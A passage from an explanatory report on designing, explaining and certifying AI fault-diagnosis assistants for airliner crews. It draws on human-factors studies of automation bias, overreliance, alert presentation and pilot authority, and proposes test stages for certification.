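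But pilots forget what they rarely use. According to Etherington and colleagues, many pilots can now go a whole career without experiencing a failure, and well-trained pilots still get confused by unreliable airspeed, even though airlines have introduced special training for it. A system update could also make earlier training misleading. So the trim warning should stay in the message even if every pilot has learned about it.

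### Voice, display or touch

EASA suggests using speech when pilots' hands are busy, and visual or touch signals when there is a lot to listen to (HF-24). When the vane fails, the crew's hands, eyes and ears are all busy. The captain is holding a column that is already shaking, so he or she probably wouldn't notice a vibration alert there. The first officer is calling out disagreements, a controller may be on the radio, and both pilots need to watch the instruments. Speaking the first message once and leaving it on display is a reasonable compromise, because a pilot who didn't hear it can still read it.

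*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of speech, displays and touch at Cranfield University. Four professional pilots, with an average of 5,475 flying hours, each flew a simulated A330 alone, as if the other pilot had become incapacitated. In cruise near London, the left engine's oil overheated. An assistant worked through the engine checklist, waiting five to ten seconds before each action so that the pilot could stop it. It kept the pilot informed through a colour-coded display, a voice that narrated each step, or a throttle lever that moved by itself. Two pilots flew six scenarios, each using one of these methods, and the other two flew eight, including two that combined them. Some scenarios began with the pilot out of the seat. The researchers interviewed the pilots for about 20 minutes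 after each scenario.

The pilots disliked the narration, mainly because it could drown out radio calls. They wanted speech only for important events, with tones or chimes for routine ones. One liked having a voice but wanted to be able to silence it. Another objected that it read out the checklist instead of reporting the assistant's actions, which the pilot could have compared with the checklist. Saunders and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the interviews that the narration helped pilots follow the assistant's actions. These findings are consistent with speaking the first vane message and only displaying the rest.

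The timing caused just as much trouble. Before the experiment, the pilots had estimated how long each step should take, but in the simulator they found the assistant too fast. Longer delays might not have helped, since one pilot said the delays would only keep a pilot watching the countdown. The same pilot realised that one step was the pilot's to do only after its timer ran out with no result. The assistant also left some pilots with a half-finished checklist and no clear idea of where to take over. They suggested a button to start the assistant when they were ready.

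The assistant also put the checklist before its consequences. The aircraft was too high to stay level on one engine, so shutting down the left engine required the pilots to add thrust on the right one, descend and tell the controller. They wanted to do these things first. A message such as "shutdown will require descent" would have been more useful than a running account of the steps.

The pilots also thought turning off the engine's master switch was too serious for the assistant to do alone. One said a captain might decide to leave the engine running. A system that recommends shutting down an engine should therefore explain why before that step and let the pilot move the switch. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system could make one movement of such a switch and the pilot could make a second.

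These findings are mostly useful as design ideas because the study involved only four pilots and one fairly slow fault. The assistant also did not have to diagnose anything, and the researchers asked the pilots for their opinions but did not test how well they understood the situation.

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, review other attempts to get pilots' attention. One system, FETA, tracks a pilot's eyes and speaks a prompt such as "check speed" if the pilot has not looked at an instrument for too long. In an A320 simulator, five professional pilots looked at the neglected instruments more. But their workload and speed errors rose slightly in the easier landings, so the prompts did not reliably improve their flying. Causse and colleagues also note that the voice could clash with radio calls.

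EASA would like messages to change form automatically to suit the pilot's state, at first by proposing a change that the pilot can refuse (HF-25). Causse and colleagues describe AdaptiveCoPilot, which switches between visual, spoken and written guidance according to workload measured from brain activity. Eight licensed pilots tried it on preflight procedures in a virtual-reality cockpit. They finished tasks faster and spent more time in a favourable mental state than with the comparison versions, one of which changed the guidance at random. In the first minute of an emergency, however, a proposal to change the form of a message would be one more interruption, and a fixed sequence that pilots know from training would probably work better.

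A startled pilot may not take in a message in any form. Saunders and colleagues describe an assistant, studied by HAIKU, that helps a single pilot recover from startle by directing attention to the most relevant instruments. Causse and colleagues describe an assistant of this kind called FOCUS, which pulses the cockpit lights in a ten-second breathing rhythm and simulates a calm heartbeat of 60 beats a minute through a wristband. It also highlights readings the pilot may have missed. Five pilots tried it in an A320 simulator and gave positive feedback, but it could not yet detect startle automatically. Highlighting one instrument seems well suited to the first seconds of the vane failure, but a pilot with an active stick shaker may not welcome a pulsing light and a wristband too.

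### Diagrams and shorter checklists

Once the aircraft is under control, a diagram can show what a fault affects more quickly than a list can. Many airliners have diagrams, known as synoptic pages, of systems such as hydraulics and fuel, but few have one that shows how flight data travel from the sensors to the displays and the automation. NASA developed one that does in a series of experiments on how crews manage information. Etherington and colleagues explain that it shows valid data in green, usable data of reduced quality in white, and invalid data in amber.

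Without such a diagram, a crew can be badly misinformed. *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues) describes simulator sessions with two recently certified aircraft types in which the pitot probes failed one after another. Neither aircraft indicated the first failure to the pilots. After the third, one aircraft switched to a calculated airspeed and alerted the crew. The other reported that the standby airspeed, the only correct one left, had failed, and its automation continued to follow the bad data.

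NASA tested its diagrams with twelve airline crews in a 737-800 simulator. Each crew flew a normal flight and then two flights with failures, one with a hydraulic leak and one with a blocked pitot tube on the captain's side. The blocked tube produced an IAS DISAGREE message after about ten seconds and a false overspeed warning that did not stop. For one failure, the crew had the usual 737 displays and an electronic version of the usual checklist. For the other, they had diagrams that changed to show the effects of the failure, and a shorter checklist.

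NASA shortened the checklists by moving their notes about failed equipment to the diagrams. The diagrams also gave landing distances that pilots would otherwise have had to look up in tables and sometimes interpolate. Etherington and colleagues found that the diagrams and checklists significantly improved the pilots' responses to failures.

This is more convincing than the Cranfield study, because there were more crews, the failures were complicated, and the researchers compared the new displays with the old ones. But every crew used the new displays last, after practising with them on the normal flight, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the shorter checklists.

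For the imaginary airliner, the diagram could show the left vane in amber, with amber lines to the captain's instruments, the stick shaker and the automatic trim. It would replace the written list of what still uses the vane. It would not show why the system flagged the vane as suspect, and if the diagnosis were wrong, the diagram would be wrong too.

A checklist can also leave out too much. In NASA's series of experiments, most of the pilots departed from the procedure where they did not understand a step. Designers can safely move a list of failed equipment to a diagram, but a few words of explanation may keep the crew from skipping a step whose purpose isn't obvious.

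### How much detail pilots want

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots about AI for about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots and one had flown for an airline. The pilots wanted reasons especially when the system's advice differed from their own view. This is a good argument for explaining the stick shaker without waiting for a request, because a captain who feels the column shake has good reason to expect a stall.

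The pilots also said they check gauges quickly by looking for anything outside the normal range, rather than reading every number. With a checklist, they know how the aircraft should react to each step and watch for that. Evidence for a diagnosis could likewise include the expected value, since "Right vane 7°, expected 7°" is easier to check than a reading alone.

Their bigger worry was that AI would add to their work in complicated situations, for instance by producing unsuitable alerts that they would have to dismiss. They also insisted on making the final decision. However, none of the four had experienced a highly critical failure, so they may not have known what they would want in one.

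Causse and colleagues report that seven professional pilots made more accurate and timely decisions to abandon a landing with HARVIS, an assistant related to the rerouting tool of the same name. The pilots trusted it more when it gave its reasoning, but their workload did not fall.

The number of options also affects pilots' decisions. The six pilots in the HAIKU study compared assistants that offered three routes, two routes or, for minor threats, a single route. They preferred having several but decided faster with one. Hentati and colleagues suspect that pilots sometimes accepted a single route even if it was not the best one for them. In the first seconds of the vane failure, when the procedure is settled, the assistant should probably recommend one action. It can offer a choice of airports later, when the crew has time to compare them.

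EASA expects users with little trust in a system to ask for more detail, and it allows the designer, the user or the system itself to set the level of detail. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, compared two versions of a DLR assistant that revealed different amounts about its workings. The more open version did not necessarily raise pilots' trust, but it helped them judge whether their trust was justified. This is better for safety than simply raising trust, because a pilot should trust a doubtful diagnosis less.

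Letting users set the level of detail also creates a problem on a flight deck with two pilots. If the captain had chosen brief messages and the first officer detailed ones, only one of them might see the trim warning. The first two messages should be the same for everyone, and personal settings should affect only the extra detail pilots request.

DLR has run a larger study that directly examined how much information pilots need about the AI to trust it. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA, an assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing for the EU project JARVIS. According to DLR (2025), each pilot flew three situations in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without, while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their decisions, workload and situation awareness. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an account from CORDIS, the EU's research information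 service, describes the data as still under evaluation, and DLR does not appear to have published the results since.

The results, when they appear, may not show how much information is enough. Comparing flights with and without the assistant can show whether it helps, but the researchers would also need to compare different amounts of information. The published descriptions don't mention such a comparison, although the eye tracking and the pilots' comments could provide some evidence.

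The DARWIN project, also funded by the EU, has tested a digital co-pilot in flight. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights that four test pilots made in a light aircraft in Italy in May 2025. The pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness. The system responded to drowsiness with several levels of alert and an offer to take over tasks, and to incapacitation by starting an automatic emergency landing. DLR's *DARWIN* page reports that the trials confirmed lower workload and better situation awareness, but gives no figures. None of these emergencies was a fault in the aircraft, so the trials provide little evidence on how to explain one.

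## Helping the crew catch a wrong diagnosis

A clear, timely message that the left vane has failed can leave the crew worse off than no diagnosis if the message is wrong. Pilots who have been given a cause tend to look for signs of it. *Line pilot performance of memory items* describes this as confirmation bias, in which people attend to cues that support a belief and discount cues that contradict it. People under stress are also worse at considering alternatives and use less of the available information.

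The crew's response to a wrong diagnosis can hide the original fault. If the system diagnoses a fault in the right engine when the problem is in the left, the crew may shut down the only healthy engine. This also stops that engine's generator and hydraulic pump, which sets off new alerts that may look like more evidence that the right engine was faulty. Without a diagnosis, the crew might still be comparing the two engines.

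Pilots can make this mistake without any AI. The crew of the corporate jet that stalled in 1991 trusted the wrong airspeed indicator because the other one had malfunctioned on the previous flight. An AI system might have pointed out the error or made the same one by giving too much weight to the earlier fault.

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output when the evidence to reject it is available. By this definition, a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis is not overreliant if the display hid the evidence against it, but the aircraft is in just as much danger. Designers therefore have to make the evidence available and get pilots to use it.

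### Early experiments with false alerts and bad advice

In the 1990s, long before anyone proposed learned models for cockpits, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this problem, which they called automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the researchers reminded them that five indicators of an engine fire were available besides the EICAS message. EICAS then falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

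Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would lead them to check more carefully, and found no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this result came from an analysis after the experiment, so it doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so a pilot may sincerely but mistakenly report having confirmed a fire.

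In *Automation*, Skitka measured the effect of an unreliable aid more precisely. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the students without an aid. Overall, though, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 in 100 events to 89.

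A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or teaching students that they must check. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still 43%. Airline pilots, who have far more training than these students, also followed the false fire alert.

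The form of the advice matters too. A status display shows what is happening, while a command display tells the pilot what to do about it. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Both displays helped when they were right. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

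An aid that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. Let *a* be the crew's success rate with a correct diagnosis, *b* the rate with a wrong one and *c* the rate with none. If the system is right with probability *p*, it improves the average when:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 95%, *b* is 40% and *c* is 80%. The system then raises the crews' overall success rate only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, crews succeed in 89.5% of cases, but more than half of their failures follow a wrong diagnosis.

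Suppose a better display raises the crew's success rate after a wrong diagnosis from 40% to 60%, but the extra checking lowers it after a correct one from 95% to 94%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, overall success rises from 89.5% to 90.6%. With one that is right 99% of the time, it falls from 94.5% to 93.7%. Slowing down every response becomes harder to justify as a system gets more reliable, so designers should concentrate checks on actions where a mistake would be catastrophic.

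The third classic experiment, reported by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, examined how pilots worked with a tool for changing an aircraft's route. The researchers were concerned about "brittleness", meaning that such tools can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports that 30 pilots took part and that 27 airline dispatchers later completed an identical experiment. The researchers compared versions of the tool with increasing amounts of automation, and later researchers cite the work as evidence that computer recommendations can increase overreliance. A diagnostic system could pose a similar danger if it had to choose from a list of faults that did not include the real one.

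### Do explanations cure overreliance?

Pilots who see the system's reasons sometimes notice when those reasons are bad, but this depends on whether they can check the diagnosis.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI model suggested an answer. For 97 participants, the display also used the explanation method LIME to highlight the words that had most influenced the model. The researchers analysed 14 biographies that the model had classified wrongly, and measured the difficulty of each by how much participants disagreed about it without AI.

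On easy biographies, people with explanations agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people without them. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones agreement was slightly higher with explanations. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI, but not for how often people chose the right profession. With or without explanations, people chose the wrong answer more often when the AI had suggested it than when they worked without AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on hard decisions, people have no answer of their own to check the AI against.

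This was one online task with no danger and no time pressure, so the percentages would not carry over to a flight deck. The pattern is still worrying, because a crew needs a diagnosis most when they can't work out the fault themselves.

Explanations were more helpful in other experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less work than doing the task. A large maze takes effort to solve, but a person can follow a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's suggestions. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. Here too, people could compare the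 explanation with the text in front of them.

These results are compatible because an explanation can help even with a hard problem if it points to something the user can check. For the vane, "the stick shaker contributed most to this diagnosis" may describe the calculation accurately, but it gives the captain little to check. "Right vane 7°, pitch minus climb angle 7°" is much better because the first officer can compare these values with the instruments.

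### Recommendations compared with continuous support

The most relevant later experiment gave pilots a recommendation with a hidden flaw. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots choose diversion airports in a desktop A320 simulator. Eight pilots used each of four versions of an assistant:

- The recommendation version appeared after an emergency and suggested up to three airports.
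- The continuous version marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one.
- The combined version marked problems in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline version listed the same airport information without marking or ranking anything.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport while the aircraft was flying there. The assistant's first choice was Hanover, which had good ground connections but was filling up with other diverted flights. The assistant did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. The researchers counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as overreliant.

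| Version | Overreliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant, so the ranking of the three AI versions is uncertain. The pilots' comments help explain the results. Both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had set the suggestions aside and looked for options themselves. Continuous support encouraged more of this independent thinking but could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were fine.

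The experiment also tested whether recommendations save time. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the baseline, and those with continuous support about 99 seconds sooner. Pilots with both were fastest, deciding 119 seconds sooner. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence was weaker. Zhang and colleagues think that pilots who had already been considering airports could use a recommendation to confirm their plan, while the others had to check the recommendation first.

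The heart-attack scenario is useful evidence about speed under pressure but not about overreliance, because 31 of the 32 pilots, including seven of the eight in the baseline group, chose the airport that the assistant favoured. The pilots also worked alone and did not have to diagnose a technical fault. For diagnosis, the experiment mainly supports the idea that a recommendation is safer if pilots have already started to form their own view.

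Continuous support could do this for faults that develop slowly. If the display shows an engine gradually running hotter than expected, the crew can start thinking about it before the system reaches a diagnosis. Continuous support would help less with a vane that fails at takeoff. Even in the diversion experiment, pilots who first had to deal with the failed engine lost some of the benefit of their earlier preparation.

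### What controllers noticed on an agent's display

Experts can sometimes find an AI system's mistakes when a display shows what the system treats as relevant. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), air traffic controllers commented while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon calculated the best plans for several aircraft together. When an agent dealt with one aircraft, the display marked the others that the agent treated as constraints on its decision.

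The controllers could see that Hawk was sometimes too cautious. In one case, it had marked an aircraft as relevant because one aircraft might catch up with another, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers knew was "basically nothing". They also noticed when Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, although they couldn't tell why. Falcon's display showed complete plans as well as relevant aircraft, and the controllers found it harder to interpret.

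The flight-deck equivalent would be a display of the readings that support a diagnosis. With it, a pilot might notice that the system had relied on the captain's airspeed reading, which both pilots already distrusted. The diagram of data sources described earlier could mark the supporting readings without a separate page.

The findings are preliminary, because this was a formative study meant to improve the design. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how many errors they missed. The controllers were watching the agents rather than handling an emergency. They were also experts in the kind of decision the agents were making, whereas few pilots have comparable experience of diagnosing a faulty vane.

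### Building checks into the procedure

The best place for a check is between the diagnosis and an action that the crew can't easily undo. Suppose the right engine's exhaust temperature on the imaginary airliner starts to read too high in cruise. With invented figures, the system gives a 70% probability to a damaged turbine and 30% to a faulty temperature sensor. It could proceed as follows:

1. It shows the temperature, vibration and fuel flow of both engines, with the expected values, before it names a cause.
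2. The pilot monitoring says what he or she thinks is wrong.
3. The system shows both diagnoses and their probabilities: "Turbine damage 70%. Temperature sensor fault 30%."
4. It names one check that would separate them: "Compare right engine vibration and fuel flow with left."
5. The crew reduces thrust if the checklist calls for it, since they can restore it later.
6. Before anyone cuts off the fuel, both pilots confirm which engine is affected and why.

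Step 1 puts the evidence before the conclusion, so the pilots can start to think for themselves. EASA describes a similar arrangement under HF-08, in which the human and the AI system work separately and then share their solutions. A captain in the diversion experiment said that if the captain announces a preferred airport first, the first officer is likely to agree, and the crew loses the benefit of a second opinion.

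This order gives the crew less help while they are thinking. It also makes no sense when a delay would be dangerous, as with the trim warning after the vane failure. In such cases, the system should name the cause immediately and show the evidence with it.

Step 3 keeps an alternative diagnosis on display. A long list of unlikely faults would distract the crew, so the system should show only the alternative that would most change what they do. In the vane example, that is a real stall, even though an air data computer fault is more likely. The alternative should stay visible until the crew or the system has evidence against it. If it disappeared after a few seconds, a pilot who came back from talking to a controller might assume the system had ruled it out.

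The check in step 4 works because a damaged turbine usually affects other readings, while a bad temperature sensor affects only its own reading. Suppose vibration or fuel flow is abnormal in 80% of turbine failures and 5% of sensor failures. If either is abnormal, the probability of turbine damage rises from 70% to 97%. If both are normal, it falls to 33%, and the sensor becomes the more likely fault. The crew might then leave the engine running at reduced thrust and keep watching it.

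A good check also has to use a source that doesn't share the suspected fault. A second display of the same exhaust temperature would show the same wrong number. The system should name a specific check, because students who saw "Verify" on every instruction checked no better than those who didn't see it. That "compare vibration" would work better is an inference, because those experiments didn't test a specific check.

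In step 6, the second pilot should read the engine instruments as well as the system's message. Otherwise both pilots may confirm the same mistake. Under HF-04, EASA recommends cross-checks for some of the AI system's decisions, modelled on the existing rule that a second person verifies certain actions. EASA notes that cross-checks also keep the second person aware of what is happening. But adding a second student did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, so each pilot needs a definite task in the cross-check.

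An engine fire leaves less time, so the system should not delay the manufacturer's fire procedure to get a better diagnosis. But it could show any conflicting readings while the crew carries out the first reversible steps.

### When the pilot disagrees

The corollary to HF-06 requires the system to process the pilot's arguments and act on them. How the system should respond depends on what the pilot has added.

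| What the pilot does | How the system should respond | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reports something new: "Left pitot heater has failed" | Recalculate and show what changed | Ignoring a fact it cannot sense |
| Doubts a reading: "Right vane may be stuck" | Remove that reading and diagnose again | Treating a doubt as proof |
| Prefers another cause but gives no new evidence | Keep the ranking and suggest a check | Agreeing just because the pilot insists |
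| Rejects the advice and acts differently | Support the pilot's plan and watch for danger | Repeating the diagnosis |

The heater report shows why the system should weigh a pilot's argument as evidence rather than obey it. Suppose a pilot is 20 times as likely to report a failed pitot heater when the pitot probe is at fault as when the vane is. The three alerts alone put the odds at about 27 to 1 in favour of the vane, and the report cuts them to 1.3 to 1. The two diagnoses are now almost equally likely, so the system should change its message. If the system also has data showing that the vanes disagree, the odds start at about 1,260 to 1 and fall to 63 to 1. A vane fault is still much more likely, and the system can display the reason: "A pitot fault would rarely make the vanes disagree."

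These odds compare only two single faults. The pilot's report might instead point to a fault missing from the list, such as a loss of power to all the heaters on the left side, which could let both the vane and the probe freeze. If the system can't assess that possibility, it should display that limitation. The pilot may have found a gap in the model that recalculating with the same model would miss.

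A doubtful reading is easier to handle. If the first officer suspects the right vane, the system can exclude its reading and compare the left vane with pitch minus climb angle. The left vane reads 28° and the subtraction gives 7°, so the left vane still looks wrong. The system can then tell the crew that the diagnosis no longer depends on the reading they distrust.

Pilots who can adjust the system's assumptions may mistake their own opinion for independent support for it. In the diversion experiment, some pilots changed the assistant's criteria until it recommended the airport they preferred, then took its agreement as confirmation. One pilot tried this and failed, which led him to reconsider. Changing a bad criterion is reasonable, but the new result partly reflects the pilot's own opinion. A diagnostic system should make this clear with a message such as "Pitot fault now ranked first because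 you excluded both vanes."

The system should also keep the crew's working diagnosis separate from its own. Under HF-03, EASA wants the system to be able to change its picture of the situation when the user asks. If that meant overwriting its own diagnosis, the system might miss evidence that the pilot was wrong. It could instead plan with the pilot's diagnosis and continue to test both. If the two diagnoses lead to the same airport and the same precautions, the disagreement doesn't have to be resolved in flight.

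### When the pilot is wrong

HF-07 deals with poor decisions by the pilot in time-critical situations. EASA says that the system should judge a decision by the information the pilot had and the goals they had to balance, and that a decision need not be perfect if the pilot can correct it later. So the system should interrupt if the crew are about to lose control, run out of fuel or shut down the wrong engine, but not just because they chose the airport it ranked second.

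On the corporate jet in 1991, the crew had some reason to distrust the captain's airspeed, but it was falling after they reduced power, as a correct reading would. A system built to meet HF-07 could have compared both airspeeds with pitch and thrust and displayed the warning "Captain's airspeed probably correct. Speed low." This would be more useful than "Incorrect action" because it tells the crew what they had missed.

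If the crew does not respond to a warning, a second one makes sense if the danger has grown or new evidence has appeared. It should state the change, such as "Speed still falling, ten knots above stall." Repeating the warning makes less sense if the crew has heard it, given a reason and chosen a safe alternative. For a switch that could shut down a healthy engine, the system could prompt for a second confirmation. It should not lock the switch, because the pilot might be right and a Level 2 system has to let the pilot override it.

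The system also needs to recognise when the crew is short of time. EASA suggests using the phase of flight, how quickly the pilot is operating the controls, or signs of stress in the pilot's voice. Phase of flight is by far the simplest. Voice stress could be misleading, since how calm a pilot sounds is not a reliable guide to whether he or she is right. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position from December 2025 by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, also warns that biomonitoring, such as tracking eyes or heart rate, collects deeply personal data. The two pilot unions want it to be voluntary and limited to supporting the crew and safety.

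An HF-07 warning can be wrong. If the system misdiagnoses a real stall as a false alarm, a second, more urgent message would make the error worse. The check that triggers the warning should therefore use evidence that the original diagnosis did not use, wherever possible. If there is none, the system should describe the disagreement without indicating which side is right.

### How much authority should the system have?

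ECA and IFALPA want the pilot to stay in control. They say that an AI system should present options, never a fixed outcome, and should explain how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose which option to take, if any, start the action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI system's output. They also consider black-box systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft. One of their reasons is that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and the pilot might choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards rather than the safest one.

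More capable automation could threaten union members' jobs, but the cockpit experiments support much of the unions' position. Their rule on options is harder to apply in the first seconds of the vane failure, when a list of options would only slow the crew down. Offering options also does not prevent overreliance by itself. The assistant that led six of eight pilots to overlook the traffic in Hanover offered up to three airports.

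The case for giving AI more authority is mainly about speed and attention. EASA points out that an AI system can monitor more measurements than a person, and faster, so it could notice a rapidly changing situation first. A busy pilot can also fixate on one solution. Four pilots in the diversion experiment thought AI could help correct human errors, for example because it does not overlook things under time pressure. One wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit. The aviation industry also has a commercial motive. Zhang and colleagues describe flying with a single pilot as one of its long-standing goals. Without a second pilot, the AI system would have to do some of the cross-checking.

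This case is convincing when the pilot can't act. If a lone pilot is unconscious, an automatic landing with some risk of error is better than none. The case is much weaker when the pilots are alert and the system might have the wrong diagnosis. On Lion Air 610, MCAS had the authority to move the trim in response to a single faulty vane. MCAS was not an AI system, but a learned model with that authority and the same bad input could do the same.

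An AI system's authority to act without asking could therefore depend on the action as well as on the system's average accuracy. It might reasonably bring up a checklist or tune a radio on its own, because the crew can easily reverse either. It should leave the fuel cutoff to the pilots while they are able to use it, even if its diagnoses are usually right.

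## Testing the system and showing that it meets the requirement

Before an AI system can diagnose faults on an airliner, its maker has to convince EASA that the diagnoses are good enough and that crews handle failures better with them. EASA sets no specific tests for HF-06, so the maker could propose a sequence of six stages.

| Stage | What the company does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
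| List the faults | Writes down the faults and combinations that the system should diagnose, and those it does not cover | A reviewer finds a dangerous fault that is on neither list |
| Inject them in simulation | Runs each fault at different sizes, in different weather and phases of flight | The simulated symptoms don't match recordings of real faults |
| Measure the diagnosis | Compares each diagnosis with the fault that was injected | The system misses the pass mark for a dangerous fault, even if its average is good |
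| Measure the explanation | Removes the cited evidence and reruns the diagnosis | The cited reasons made no difference |
| Test with crews | Compares crews with and without the system, and includes some wrong diagnoses | Crews do worse with the system, or follow a wrong diagnosis into an action they can't undo |
| Monitor in service | Compares each diagnosis with what engineers find on the ground | Errors are more common than the tests predicted |

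This order leaves the most expensive tests until late, so late changes are costly too. If the crew trial leads the company to retrain its model, it has to measure the diagnoses and explanations again, because the new model may make different mistakes.

The list of faults to test can start from the aircraft's existing safety assessment, which describes how its parts can fail. Maintenance records and accident reports will add faults that nobody predicted. Combinations make the list grow quickly, since 40 faults can form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A computer could simulate every pair in every phase of flight. For larger groups, engineers would probably concentrate on faults with a shared cause, such as failures of the parts that fragments of a burst turbine could cut.

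The simulated faults also need to vary in how they develop. A vane that sticks at one angle can look normal until the aircraft changes pitch, and a vane that drifts slowly has no obvious moment of failure. People other than the system's builders should inject the faults. Otherwise the test may reuse cases from the design, as Abbott's test of Draphys did with four of its eight accidents.

### Measuring the diagnosis

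The isolation rate is the share of injected faults that the system correctly names. If a company injects 1,000 faults, and the system detects 950 and correctly names 900, the isolation rate is 90%. Dividing by the 950 detected faults would give almost 95%, but it would leave out the 50 that the system missed. A system can also score well by listing many possible faults every time, so the company should report how long the lists were.

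Time to isolation runs from the start of the fault until the system settles on the right diagnosis. Counting how often the diagnosis arrived before the crew needed it is more useful than averaging these times, because an average can be misleading. If the system takes 5 seconds in nine runs and 100 seconds in the tenth, the average is 14.5 seconds, which doesn't describe any of the runs. For the faulty vane, the system fails if the trim warning comes after the flaps are up, however quick it is on average.

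Engineers should measure false alarms per flight hour, which takes far more hours of normal flying than a simulator can provide. They can get those hours by replaying recordings of past flights through the system, provided the recordings include all the signals it uses. Someone then has to investigate each alarm, because one that seems false may be a real fault that came and went unnoticed.

The company also needs to check calibration separately for diagnoses that could lead a crew to shut something down, because good calibration on harmless faults does not guarantee good calibration on these.

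### Measuring what crews do

The most important measure for crews is the time from the first symptom to the correct action. The test has to compare this time with and without the AI diagnosis on the same flight deck, and half of the crews should fly with the system first so that practice doesn't favour either version. Crews who never take the correct action have no time to record, so the company has to report them separately rather than just drop them from the average.

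Some runs should include a deliberately wrong diagnosis, with the evidence against it displayed. The company then counts how many crews reject the diagnosis before they do anything irreversible. It also has to count how many correct diagnoses crews reject. Suppose crews reject 18 out of 20 wrong diagnoses. That is a good result if they reject only 2 out of 20 correct ones, but if they reject 15, they distrust the system in general.

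Wrong diagnoses also have to be rare and unexpected, because a crew that has caught one will probably check the next diagnosis more carefully than it would on an ordinary flight. Each crew's response to its first wrong diagnosis is therefore the cleanest result, and recruiting more crews adds much more evidence than running more scenarios with the same crews.

Researchers can measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze the simulator at moments the pilots can't predict, blank the displays, ask questions about the flight and compare the answers with the simulator's data. After the vane failure, they could ask which airspeed is correct, whether the aircraft is close to a stall, and what may happen when the flaps come up. Because a freeze interrupts the emergency and the questions may give pilots hints, it is better to measure reaction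 times in separate runs.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which pilots rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A lower score is not necessarily an improvement, because a pilot who accepts every diagnosis without checking has less to do. The company should therefore look at workload together with the number of wrong diagnoses the crews caught.

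Pilots' satisfaction is much weaker evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis and never finds out has no reason to complain. People who volunteer to try a new assistant may also like such technology more than most pilots do. Most pilots liked the HARVIS rerouting assistant, for example, but its trial could not show whether it improved their decisions. Satisfaction is still worth measuring because pilots may ignore or switch off a system that annoys them, and their complaints can be specific, as they were about the talkative assistant at Cranfield.

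### How little a small trial can prove

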